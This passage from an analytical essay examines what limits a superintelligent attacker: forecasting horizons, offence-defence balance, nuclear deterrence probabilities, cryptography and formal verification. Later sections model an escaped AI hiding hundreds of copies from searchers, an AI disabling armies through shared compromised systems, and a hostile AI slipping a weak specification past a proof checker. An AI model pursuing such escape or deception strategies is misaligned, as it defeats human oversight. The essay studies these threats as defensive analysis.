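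These results are consistent with two explanations. People and machines may both be near the limit of what anyone could predict from public information, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Or machines may be passing the human level with room to keep improving. If the limit is just above the level of the best people, the scores of better AI systems should cluster below it. The improvement between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show whether that is happening.

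### What tournaments leave out

A planner needs to know what would happen if it took a given action, but most forecasting tournament questions are about what will happen. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) regards it as settled that AI equals or beats the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but not at conditional ones. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions that began with "if". Experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

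Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner, who needs to know what an action would cause, not just what tends to accompany it. Suppose a bad economy makes voters turn against the government, and the economy stays bad after the election. A forecaster could correctly say that a bad economy is more likely if the opposition wins, but a donor would be wrong to conclude that helping the opposition would harm the economy.

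Forecasters have been poor at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and he lists this among their failures. An agent whose plans depended on what its rivals' AI could do would need forecasts of this kind.

### How scores change with distance

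Barak and Edelman's claim is about long horizons, but tournaments that report results every few months mostly test short ones, and there is less evidence on longer ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with prediction markets at different times before each question was settled. Both became more accurate as the event approached. Some models beat the market earlier on, but the market did better near the end because traders reacted more quickly to breaking news.

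The machines did relatively better further from the event, which is the opposite of what Barak and Edelman might lead one to expect. But the market's advantage closer to the event came from fresh information, so it does not show that people reason better over short periods.

Simulated worlds allow a cleaner test. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. AI models read a report on a game at turn 60 and predicted what would happen 30 to 210 turns later. The researchers then let the game continue and scored the forecasts. For numerical questions, such as how many cities a civilisation would have, the average error was 4.8 times as large for forecasts 210 turns ahead as for forecasts 30 turns ahead.

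The yes-or-no questions used the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The nine main models averaged 0.205 at 30 turns, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns, so at the two longer horizons they did worse on average than always answering 50%.

That looks like Barak and Edelman's horizon, but an absolute limit cannot explain why the models did worse than a forecaster who knows nothing. The models were also overconfident. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models could be worse in this respect. It measured the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is 1 if more capable models are always more accurate and −1 if they are always less accurate. For numerical forecasts in Freeciv, the correlation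 fell from 0.67 at 30 turns to −0.42 at 210 turns.

The same reversal appeared in real data on measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones 20 weeks ahead. They detected that growth in cases was accelerating, and their forecasts allowed for that growth to continue, but epidemics peak and decline. In one extreme case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices in Brazil during the hyperinflation of the 1980s. It noted that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

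More capable models were more accurate, as usual, on simulated series that grew in a straight line before a crash. They also did better on yes-or-no questions in Freeciv, even at the longest horizon. They lost this advantage when growth accelerated and then broke off. Telling the models that the data showed COVID-19 cases in a named country restored it, but similar information did not help with hyperinflation.

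These findings show that greater general ability does not automatically bring better long-range judgement. A forecaster who allowed for a peak in the epidemic would have done better, so the findings do not show that the future was unknowable in these cases. Merrill and colleagues compared models only with one another. The Freeciv study included people, but only ten of them, and their combined forecasts did little better than guessing. Both studies used models that were no longer the best by late 2026.

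Forecasting skill has not clearly helped people make longer-term predictions either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 and that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did equally well overall, despite the superforecasters' strong records in earlier tournaments. This result does not show how well a better forecaster could have done.

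### A ceiling is not a tie

A limit on what anyone can predict does not make all forecasters equal below that limit. Suppose a person and an AI both forecast a chaotic system, with starting errors of δ_H and δ_A. By the earlier formula, the AI's forecast stays useful for longer by

T_A − T_H = (1/λ) ln(δ_H/δ_A)

If errors double every day and a person can forecast ten days ahead, an AI with measurements a thousand times more precise can forecast twenty. Neither can predict day 30, so Barak and Edelman are right that the AI has no advantage there. But the AI can make a new forecast every day, so throughout a year-long conflict it would forecast ten days further ahead than the person.

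Computation works similarly. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a million times faster than its rival can handle an n only about 20 larger, whether the rival's limit is 30 or 300. In both prediction and computation, a huge advantage in equipment gives a modest lead, and its value depends on the contest. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* notes that a program able to predict share prices five seconds further ahead than its competitors could dominate trading. But ten days' warning of an invasion is much less useful to a government that has no troops to send.

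## War and deterrence when defence has the advantage

The offence-defence balance partly determines what troops can achieve, and political scientists have long used it to explain why some periods are more warlike than others. When the balance strongly favours defence, a brilliant attacker can lose to a competent defender who has no more troops or money.

### What makes defence strong

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the balance between offence and defence into two questions. The first is whether a country must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether countries do better to strike first or wait to be attacked, given the forces they already have.

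Jervis thought the answers depended mainly on geography and technology. Defenders usually fire from cover while attackers cross open ground, so anything that widens the ground or slows the crossing helps the defence, including mountains, oceans, large rivers and bad roads. In 1903 Arthur Balfour, the British prime minister, wrote that Russia could not use its superior numbers against the British Empire through Afghanistan as long as that country had few roads and no railways. An invader's supply lines also grow longer as it advances, and it has to leave garrisons among people fighting for their own country.

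Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann turned the idea into a ratio in 1998:

B = cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory / cost of the defender's forces

If B is 3, an attacker has to outspend the defender three to one to win. Glaser and Kaufmann assumed that both sides use their forces as well as they can, so an attacker can win at a lower spending ratio than B only if the defender makes mistakes. If B were 3 and the two budgets were equal, an attacker whose better planning doubled the effect of each dollar would still have only two thirds of what it needed. A superintelligence might also lower B by inventing a new weapon, which is harder to rule out.

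Experts have often misjudged the balance between attack and defence, even for weapons they could inspect. Before 1914 most leaders expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns produced a stalemate. Britain and France then expected defence to dominate the next war, but Germany overran France in six weeks. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early studies suggested that $20,000 missiles had made half-million-dollar tanks a poor investment, but later studies cast doubt on this. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined railways, modern artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons, and concluded that technology only occasionally favours attack or defence, and that leaders' beliefs about the balance have little effect on whether they go to war.

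Another criticism is that the result depends on how armies use their weapons. *Military Power* (2005), a review of Stephen Biddle's book of the same name, explains his view that doctrine matters as much as army size or the quality of technology. His best-known example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait after only 100 hours of ground fighting. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, Biddle attributed this mainly to the gap in skill between the two armies, and thought that advanced weapons mostly helped the coalition exploit Iraqi mistakes.

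Biddle's account gives intelligence more influence than a purely technological one would. But much of the skill he describes belongs to thousands of soldiers trained to use cover and support one another, and a better plan at headquarters cannot quickly replace their training.

### Weisiger's case against easy victories

The political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories in war. He is discussing a country that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and uses it to make better and faster military decisions, not an AI that acts for itself.

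Competent enemies randomise their moves to avoid being predictable (a "mixed strategy" in game theory), so even a perfect commander will sometimes guess wrong. However, like the museum with one guard, a country with too few troops to cover its borders gains little by randomising. Weisiger adds that a military AGI would probably have blind spots when first deployed, as the Go programs did.

Modern firepower makes it dangerous to gather troops in one place. Defenders therefore spread out under cover and give up ground slowly to gain time. An AGI might find the route through such a defence that minimises losses, but the losses would still be high. In Weisiger's words, "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". He thinks an AGI could most plausibly do much better than people in cyberwar, although isolated networks would limit the damage.

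Greater speed might let drone swarms overwhelm a local defence. Weisiger expects the other side to respond with jamming, nets and attacks on whichever system is doing the most harm. An army that relied on AGI would have to keep replacing its machines, so its success would depend on how quickly factories could supply them.

In a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) consider how AI could affect four military competitions, including quantity against quality and hiding against finding. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the central finding as an advantage for large numbers of cheap drones over a few excellent ones. If that is right, an AI without factories would be at a greater disadvantage in a future war than in a past one.

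The last obstacle Weisiger identifies is political. No message, however well phrased, will reliably persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and people who suspect that an AGI is writing the enemy's propaganda may resist harder.

### France, Ukraine, Iraq and Afghanistan

Weisiger treats the German victory of 1940 as a successful gamble. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would fall, then advanced through the Ardennes forest. If Allied generals had realised this sooner and sent troops to the Ardennes instead of the Low Countries, they could have surrounded the attackers. An AGI might have found the same plan, but it could not have removed the risk that the Allies would respond in time.

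The case also counts against Weisiger's argument, because the Allies had more tanks than Germany and still lost to a better plan. A commander who judged such risks accurately could take only the good gambles. But world conquest would probably require winning several in a row, and a plan with many steps can easily fail even if each step is likely to work. Hitler won in France, then failed to defeat Britain or the Soviet Union.

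Ukraine fits the argument better. Both armies have answered new drones with electronic jamming and simple netting, and Russia has not managed to disable Ukrainian society through cyberattacks despite a strong motive to do so. But both sides in that war adapt at human speed. If defenders need thirty days to counter each new weapon, an attacker that introduces one every sixty days has an unanswered weapon half the time, and an attacker that introduces one every thirty days always has an unanswered weapon. A fast enough designer could therefore stay ahead if its factories could retool as quickly as it changed its designs.

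The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that the advantages of defence are not automatic. American-led forces reached Baghdad in about three weeks, and Weisiger himself concludes that an army unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite one. His argument therefore applies only to countries that have prepared well.

He uses the aftermath in Iraq, together with Afghanistan, to show the limits of military success. The United States did not lack military power in either country, but it failed to impose the kind of government it wanted. In a more recent example, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (November 2026) reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it bargain away its nuclear programme had not yet succeeded.

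These cases are good evidence that a victorious army may not get the political result it wants, but weaker evidence that people could stop a conqueror with different aims. The United States wanted governments that could survive with local support, and it accepted some limits on the force it used. An attacker that wanted only to prevent organised opposition, or did not care whether the inhabitants lived, would depend less on their consent.

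### Three hundred warheads

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage, because a country that would lose every battle might still destroy its attacker's cities. Jervis observed that nuclear weapons have much the same effect as a strong defence, even though there is no real defence against them, because attacking makes no sense if the attacker will be destroyed in return. This effect depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack.

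Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might affect deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet can hardly force it to do anything on the issues it cares about most. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons, stop any that survive from being launched, or shoot them down in flight.

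Suppose a country has n warheads and an attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

P = pⁿ

For 300 warheads, this gives the following results.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | About 2 in 100 trillion |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

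An attacker that destroys 99% of an arsenal should therefore expect retaliation. To have a 99% chance of leaving no survivors, it could miss no more than about one warhead in 30,000. However, deterrence could weaken suddenly. Improving from 90% to 99% hardly helps the attacker, but going from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of escaping retaliation from 5% to 74%.

Missile defence can produce the same jump. If an attacker destroys 99% of the warheads on the ground and its interceptors stop 90% of the rest, only one in a thousand gets through. The defender could cancel the effect by building ten times as many warheads, because with 3,000 the chance that none gets through falls back to 5%.

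All these figures assume independence, which is unrealistic. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose the 300 warheads were on three submarines, each carrying 100, and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking each one. The average number of surviving warheads would still be three, but the chance that none survived would be 97%. In the remaining 3% of cases, at least 100 warheads would survive.

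A shared command system is another way for many weapons to fail at once. Let c be the chance that an attacker disables it so thoroughly that no surviving weapon can be launched. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation becomes

P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If p is 99% and c is 50%, the chance rises from 5% to about 52%, even though the attacker is no better at finding weapons. Nuclear states try to keep c small. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

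Attackers can suffer from correlated failures too. If there is a 10% chance that the defender's decoys have misled the whole search, an attacker's chance of success falls from 97% to about 87%.

The number of surviving weapons needed to deter an attack is partly a political question. Winter-Levy reports that most academic specialists see little point in destroying 90% of a large arsenal, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage anyway, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A less cautious attacker might accept odds that would deter most governments.

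### Hiding from a better searcher

The RAND researcher Edward Geist doubts that AI will make nuclear forces easy enough to find. Lin (2025), reviewing Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains that part of the problem is unreliable data. Sensors fail and enemies plant false reports, and deciding which data to ignore requires a theory that can't come from the data alone. Working out what is happening from many conflicting reports also has high computational complexity, so each new source of data can add more work than computers can finish in time.

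Lin, like Branwen, replies that the worst cases may be rare and that nearly perfect answers are often much easier to compute. But a nearly perfect answer is not enough for a disarming strike, because a program that located 297 of 300 warheads would still leave three for retaliation.

Geist's point about deception is more persuasive. He expects AI to be especially useful to the side that is hiding, because that side knows its own forces and can test its tricks against simulated attacks, while the searcher has to guess how the hider will respond. Another review of the book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception.

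Submarines are hard to find because they move quietly through tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Winter-Levy says that nuclear submarines can have such trouble detecting one another that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signs from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find them, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine from an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concluded in September that physics still kept the seas far from transparent, despite advances in AI.

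On land, China and Russia can move missiles on large trucks. Governments can hide the trucks under nets or in tunnels, build dummies, or drive the real ones faster. These methods do not require AI as good as the attacker's. The attacker must find all its targets at nearly the same moment and cannot rehearse the attack on them.

Defenders do not always adapt in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was sometimes quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. This never gave the United States a reliable way to disarm the Soviet Union, but it shows that hiding can become less effective for years.

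Countermeasures also carry risks. Winter-Levy warns that faster trucks have more accidents, and that leaders who fear losing contact with their forces may let junior officers decide whether to launch. Perry World House reports that the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that France announced a larger arsenal the next month. Deterrence may survive such an arms race while accidental war becomes more likely.

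### If AI makes the search affordable

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the authors of *Superintelligence Strategy*, who think that progress towards superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives a more detailed account of how this might happen. He lists six things an attacker must do:

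1. Prevent the enemy from launching as soon as it detects the attack.
2. Find and destroy its submarines.
3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy its underground silos.
5. Intercept any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale argues that these have been out of reach because of their cost, not because of physical limits. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. Very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he thinks might cut deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo.

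His cost figures do not quite support the conclusion. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and its interceptor costs $10 million. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold reduction he predicts would only make the two prices equal, and the defender could add cheap decoys.

Even a tenfold reduction in the cost of rockets would be difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and 21–22% on administration and sales. If AI did all this work for free, rockets would be only two or three times cheaper. The rest of the reduction would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives one promising example, a navigation device that costs over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

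Pimpale is still right that a lead in AI could change the cost of attack relative to defence, and that building more silos would not help a country for long if its rival could destroy them more cheaply. Large satellite networks would at least be visible, giving the other side time to respond. Winter-Levy worries more about a country suddenly getting better at analysing data it already collects, because its rivals might not notice the change.

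Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could alter their conclusion if it gave an attacker new abilities faster than its targets could adapt. But they expect testing, military bureaucracy and political caution to slow the attacker too. A president told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would have to trust the AI enough to risk the country on its answer. Winter-Levy also grants that AI might produce new forms of power that bypass nuclear weapons, but he observes that sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks have a poor record of coercing nuclear states.

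### When the attacker is an AI system

Some of this evidence about states should apply to any attacker. An AI fighting a conventional war would need fuel, factories and replacement machines, and its forces would have to cross the same ground as human ones. It also could not rehearse a strike on real submarines.

Deterrence is less likely to carry over to AI systems, because it works by threatening something the attacker values. A state has cities and a government to lose, but an AI system might have only copies of itself, on computers in many countries, including the defender's own. An AI that needed people to run power stations and make chips would have a reason to avoid nuclear war, but this reason would weaken as it learned to do without people. The caution of presidents and generals also helps prevent war only while they make the decisions.

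An AI might be able to disable an army from within. Dispersal protects military units when they can fail only one at a time, but hundreds of scattered units might fail together if they all relied on the same compromised AI for orders or information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warned in September that countries were already bringing AI into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards. Horowitz (2026) suggests that states are less likely to add AI to these systems in dangerous ways when they are confident they could retaliate after an attack. A country that fears a disarming strike could therefore come to rely on AI in ways that make its forces easier to disable.

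Hiding helps the defender in a nuclear conflict, but it might help an escaped AI against people. Suppose the AI has 300 copies, and searchers have an independent 99% chance of finding each one. As with the warheads, they would have only a 5% chance of finding them all. However, a surviving copy cannot do the immediate harm that a nuclear missile can, so the searchers may be able to try again. A second search, equally good and independent of the first, would raise their chance of finding every copy to 97% if the survivors had not made more copies in the meantime.

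## What proofs, cryptography and isolation deny an attacker

A defence that depends on what attackers have not yet discovered protects least against an attacker that is unusually good at discovering things. A submarine, for example, stays hidden only until somebody finds a better way to search for it. A few defences are safer because mathematics rules out the attack itself. Others depend on how long a search would take, on the belief that some problem is hard, or on people following instructions.

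### Secrets that no calculation can reveal

The one-time pad is the strongest kind of encryption. Two people share a secret string of random bits, the pad, which is as long as the message that one of them wants to send. The sender compares each bit of the message M with the matching bit of the pad K, and writes 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. This gives the encrypted text

C = M ⊕ K

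and the receiver recovers M by comparing C with the pad in the same way.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in 1949 that an eavesdropper who intercepts C learns nothing about M except its length. For any message of n bits, exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible pads produces C, so C is equally likely whatever the message was. It follows from Bayes' rule that

P(M|C) = P(M)

If a message is encrypted with a one-time pad, the intercepted text might decrypt to "attack" under one pad and "defend" under another. No computer, however fast, can tell from the text which message was sent, because both pads are equally likely.

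The pad has to be random, secret and used only once. Shannon also proved that any system this secure needs at least as many possible keys as there are possible messages, so nobody will ever find a way to shorten the pad. The proof of security doesn't cover reused pads. In the 1940s the Soviet Union reused some of its pads, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

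Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, also stays secure however much computing power an attacker has. Suppose a bank wants any two of its five directors to be able to open a vault. It picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the vault's code, and gives each director a different point on the line. Two points fix the line and reveal the code, but a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. The real method uses arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number, so that one point gives no hint of the code. An attacker that gets one director's point by deception is no closer to opening the vault, but it could open it by deceiving a second director.

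### The cost of trying every key

One-time pads are too cumbersome for most purposes, so ordinary encryption reuses a short key. An attacker can try every key until one produces a sensible message. The table is based on 10¹⁸ guesses a second.

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10¹³ years |
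| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

The American government's standard cipher of 1977 had a 56-bit key, and 128 bits is now a common minimum. An attacker who tries every key will on average find the right one halfway through, which hardly matters when the full search would take 10¹³ years. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the defender's, a much larger advantage than defenders usually have.

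Physics also sets a limit. At room temperature, an ordinary computer must use at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules each time it erases a bit. At that rate, just counting to 2²⁵⁶ would take more energy than the Sun gives off in 10²² years.

A quantum computer could search for a key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, or 2⁶⁴ for a 128-bit key. Those steps have to run one after another, so at a billion a second they would take nearly 600 years. A 256-bit key raises the number of steps back to 2¹²⁸.

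All these figures assume that the attacker has to search. Nobody has proved that the standard ciphers have no shortcut, and the main evidence against one is that many able people have looked and failed. Ciphers are also convenient for an AI system to study, because it can test every idea on its own computer without anyone noticing.

### Systems that rest on a conjecture

Two strangers who want to communicate privately over the internet start with no shared key. Public-key cryptography solves this by letting each person publish one key and keep a related one secret. Its security depends on the assumption that nobody can work out the secret key from the public one in a reasonable time.

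RSA, an encryption system from 1977 that is still in use, depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor them efficiently. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, is unworried because engineers have never used a quantum computer to factor a number larger than 15. But the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can (press release reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Factoring therefore has to remain difficult for as long as the message needs to stay secret.

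The main replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical problem starts from the equation

b = As + e (mod q)

where A is a public table of numbers, s is the secret, e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means that the arithmetic wraps round at q. Anyone who knew b and A could find s by school algebra if there were no errors. With them, the usual method fails because each step makes the errors larger.

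Designers often build A with an algebraic pattern to save space and time. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore this pattern, assuming that these "structured" lattices are as hard to break as unstructured ones. The American standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, both rely on structured lattices.

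### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal version of its model Claude had found. The most important describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as roughly

n^(poly(k) log n)

Here n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks (the rank), and poly(k) is some fixed power of k or a sum of such powers. For fixed k, the time grows much more slowly than exponentially in n. If an attack took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while an attack taking 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

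The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). The panel found that the new attack does not break the ML-KEM or ML-DSA standards, mainly because it needs too many operations. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few against the smallest versions of both. Those versions are meant to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit cipher, so the new attack needs vastly more computation than the attacks cryptographers already knew, which were already impractical.

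The design of the standards also helps, because both keep n at 256 and gain security by increasing the rank k. The attack's advantage appears as n grows, and the computation it needs rises exponentially with a power of k. Before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that these problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In an update quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on k.

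The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It also told organisations to adopt them faster and called for an urgent review of earlier projections. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but says it is unclear whether any improvement will make the systems people use easier to break.

Some of the findings favour defenders. The model found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. A failed search does not prove that no better attack exists, but it is stronger evidence when the searcher is more capable.

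### A conjecture that failed in use

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. They do not affect the new standards, and both companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that American officials had already said companies' discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

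Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government has not said which encryption is affected, so outsiders cannot judge how serious this is. The case does show that a belief that had survived years of human scrutiny could fail once AI systems examined it. The outcome depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly everyone else can switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Other organisations will probably be slower.

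A conjecture can also fail without helping an attacker. The exponential time hypothesis held, roughly, that the time needed to solve the hardest logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. OpenAI's model refuted it in October 2026. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ unknowns or conditions, which is more than any computer could store.

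If a conjecture fails, defenders may lose all their protection or none of it, and they can't tell which in advance. A proved limit like Shannon's fails only if its assumptions do. Nobody can simply replace the conjectures with proofs, because proving even one public-key system secure against every fast attack would also prove that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, which is still a conjecture.

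Defenders can avoid relying on a single conjecture by using hybrids, which CIRG recommends. A hybrid combines two systems built on different mathematics, so an attacker has to break both. It protects less if the two are likely to fail together, as they might when one AI system is good enough at mathematics to attack both. CIRG also recommends that organisations be able to switch systems quickly, which would help even if they guessed wrongly about which would last.

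### Proving that a program does what it should

Most intruders look for mistakes in the programs around encryption rather than attack its mathematics. Large programs contain many mistakes, but formal verification can rule out whole classes of them. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and then prove that the program meets it for every possible input. A small, separate program checks each step of the proof.

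A proof that software meets its specification can stop attacks that nobody has thought of. Suppose engineers prove that a lift's controller never opens the doors between floors, whatever messages it receives. An intruder who could make the controller run any instructions could make it open the doors there. The proof therefore shows that no message can give an intruder that much control, even though the specification never mentions intruders.

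The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the core of the system and determines what each program may read, change or control. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished proving that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code match their specification. Later proofs showed that a program running on seL4 cannot read or alter data without permission, and that on some processors the machine code matches the C code.

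DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach in a programme called HACMS, which began in 2012. One of its vehicles was the Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a crew. At the start, the programme's red team of professional hackers could easily take control of the helicopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software, using seL4 to separate the flight controls from less important functions.

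In 2015 the red team had six weeks to attack the new version. The organisers gave the team more access than a real attacker could expect, including control of the part of the computer that ran the camera. The team failed to reach the flight controls from there or to disrupt the helicopter's operation.

A human team's six weeks of failure would be weak evidence that the system could withstand a superintelligent attacker. The proof is stronger evidence because the separation it establishes doesn't depend on who is attacking. But it covered the kernel and some other critical components, not the whole aircraft, and the helicopter could still have lost the use of its camera.

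### What the proof leaves out

A proof about software assumes that the hardware works correctly. In 2018, researchers revealed that many common processors could leak data from memory they were supposed to protect, so even correct software could lose secrets when running on them. The original seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written machine code were correct.

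A proof's specification may be wrong or too narrow. Mathematicians had proved important security properties of the method Wi-Fi devices use to agree on keys, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a serious weakness in it. The weakness arose when a device started using a key, a step the proofs did not cover. In the same year, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

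Like the draughts proof, a proof about a program applies only while the opponent is limited to the moves it covers, and a clever attacker will look for a way in that the specification doesn't describe. The attacker may also use the program exactly as intended. If a treasurer has the right to transfer money, even a perfectly verified payment system will carry out a transfer that a fraudster has talked the treasurer into making.

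### Cheaper proofs

Verification is rare because it takes so much work. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. At the same effort per line of code, verifying 30 million lines, roughly the size of a large modern operating system's kernel with its drivers, would take about 70,000 person-years.

By 2026, AI was quickly reducing the labour of proving programs correct. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues reported in September 2025 that language models given a specification could produce a program with a machine-checked proof 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose. The rate was 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Most of the programs were short.

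By late 2026, AI could write much longer mathematical proofs. Anthropic's four lattice papers fill 541 pages and contain 132 main theorems, and *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (每日天使, 2026) reports that AI wrote their Lean proofs. This is good evidence that proofs now take people much less work to write. It doesn't show how much work a verified operating system would take, because engineers must first decide what millions of lines of code are supposed to do. If AI cut the work per line a thousandfold, the 70,000 person-years would shrink to 70, which a large company could afford.

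People can also use proofs written by their own AI when they doubt its loyalty, because the checker will reject a false step whoever supplied it. A dishonest AI could exploit a bug in the checker, but the checker is small enough for people to examine closely, and they can run the proof through a second checker.

The specification needs more care. Szeider compared the statement that OpenAI's model had proved in Lean with the theorem in its paper, and found that the Lean version was correct but had a weaker bound. That difference was harmless, but a hostile AI asked to write both the specification and the proof could leave out the one property that mattered, and the checker would still accept the proof.

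### Networks with no connection

Organisations can also protect a network with an air gap, which separates it completely from all others. Weisiger expects AI to be most effective in cyberwar, but argues that even artificial general intelligence would have no reliable way around an air gap. This protection doesn't require flawless software, because an attacker can't exploit a machine's flaws with messages that never reach it.

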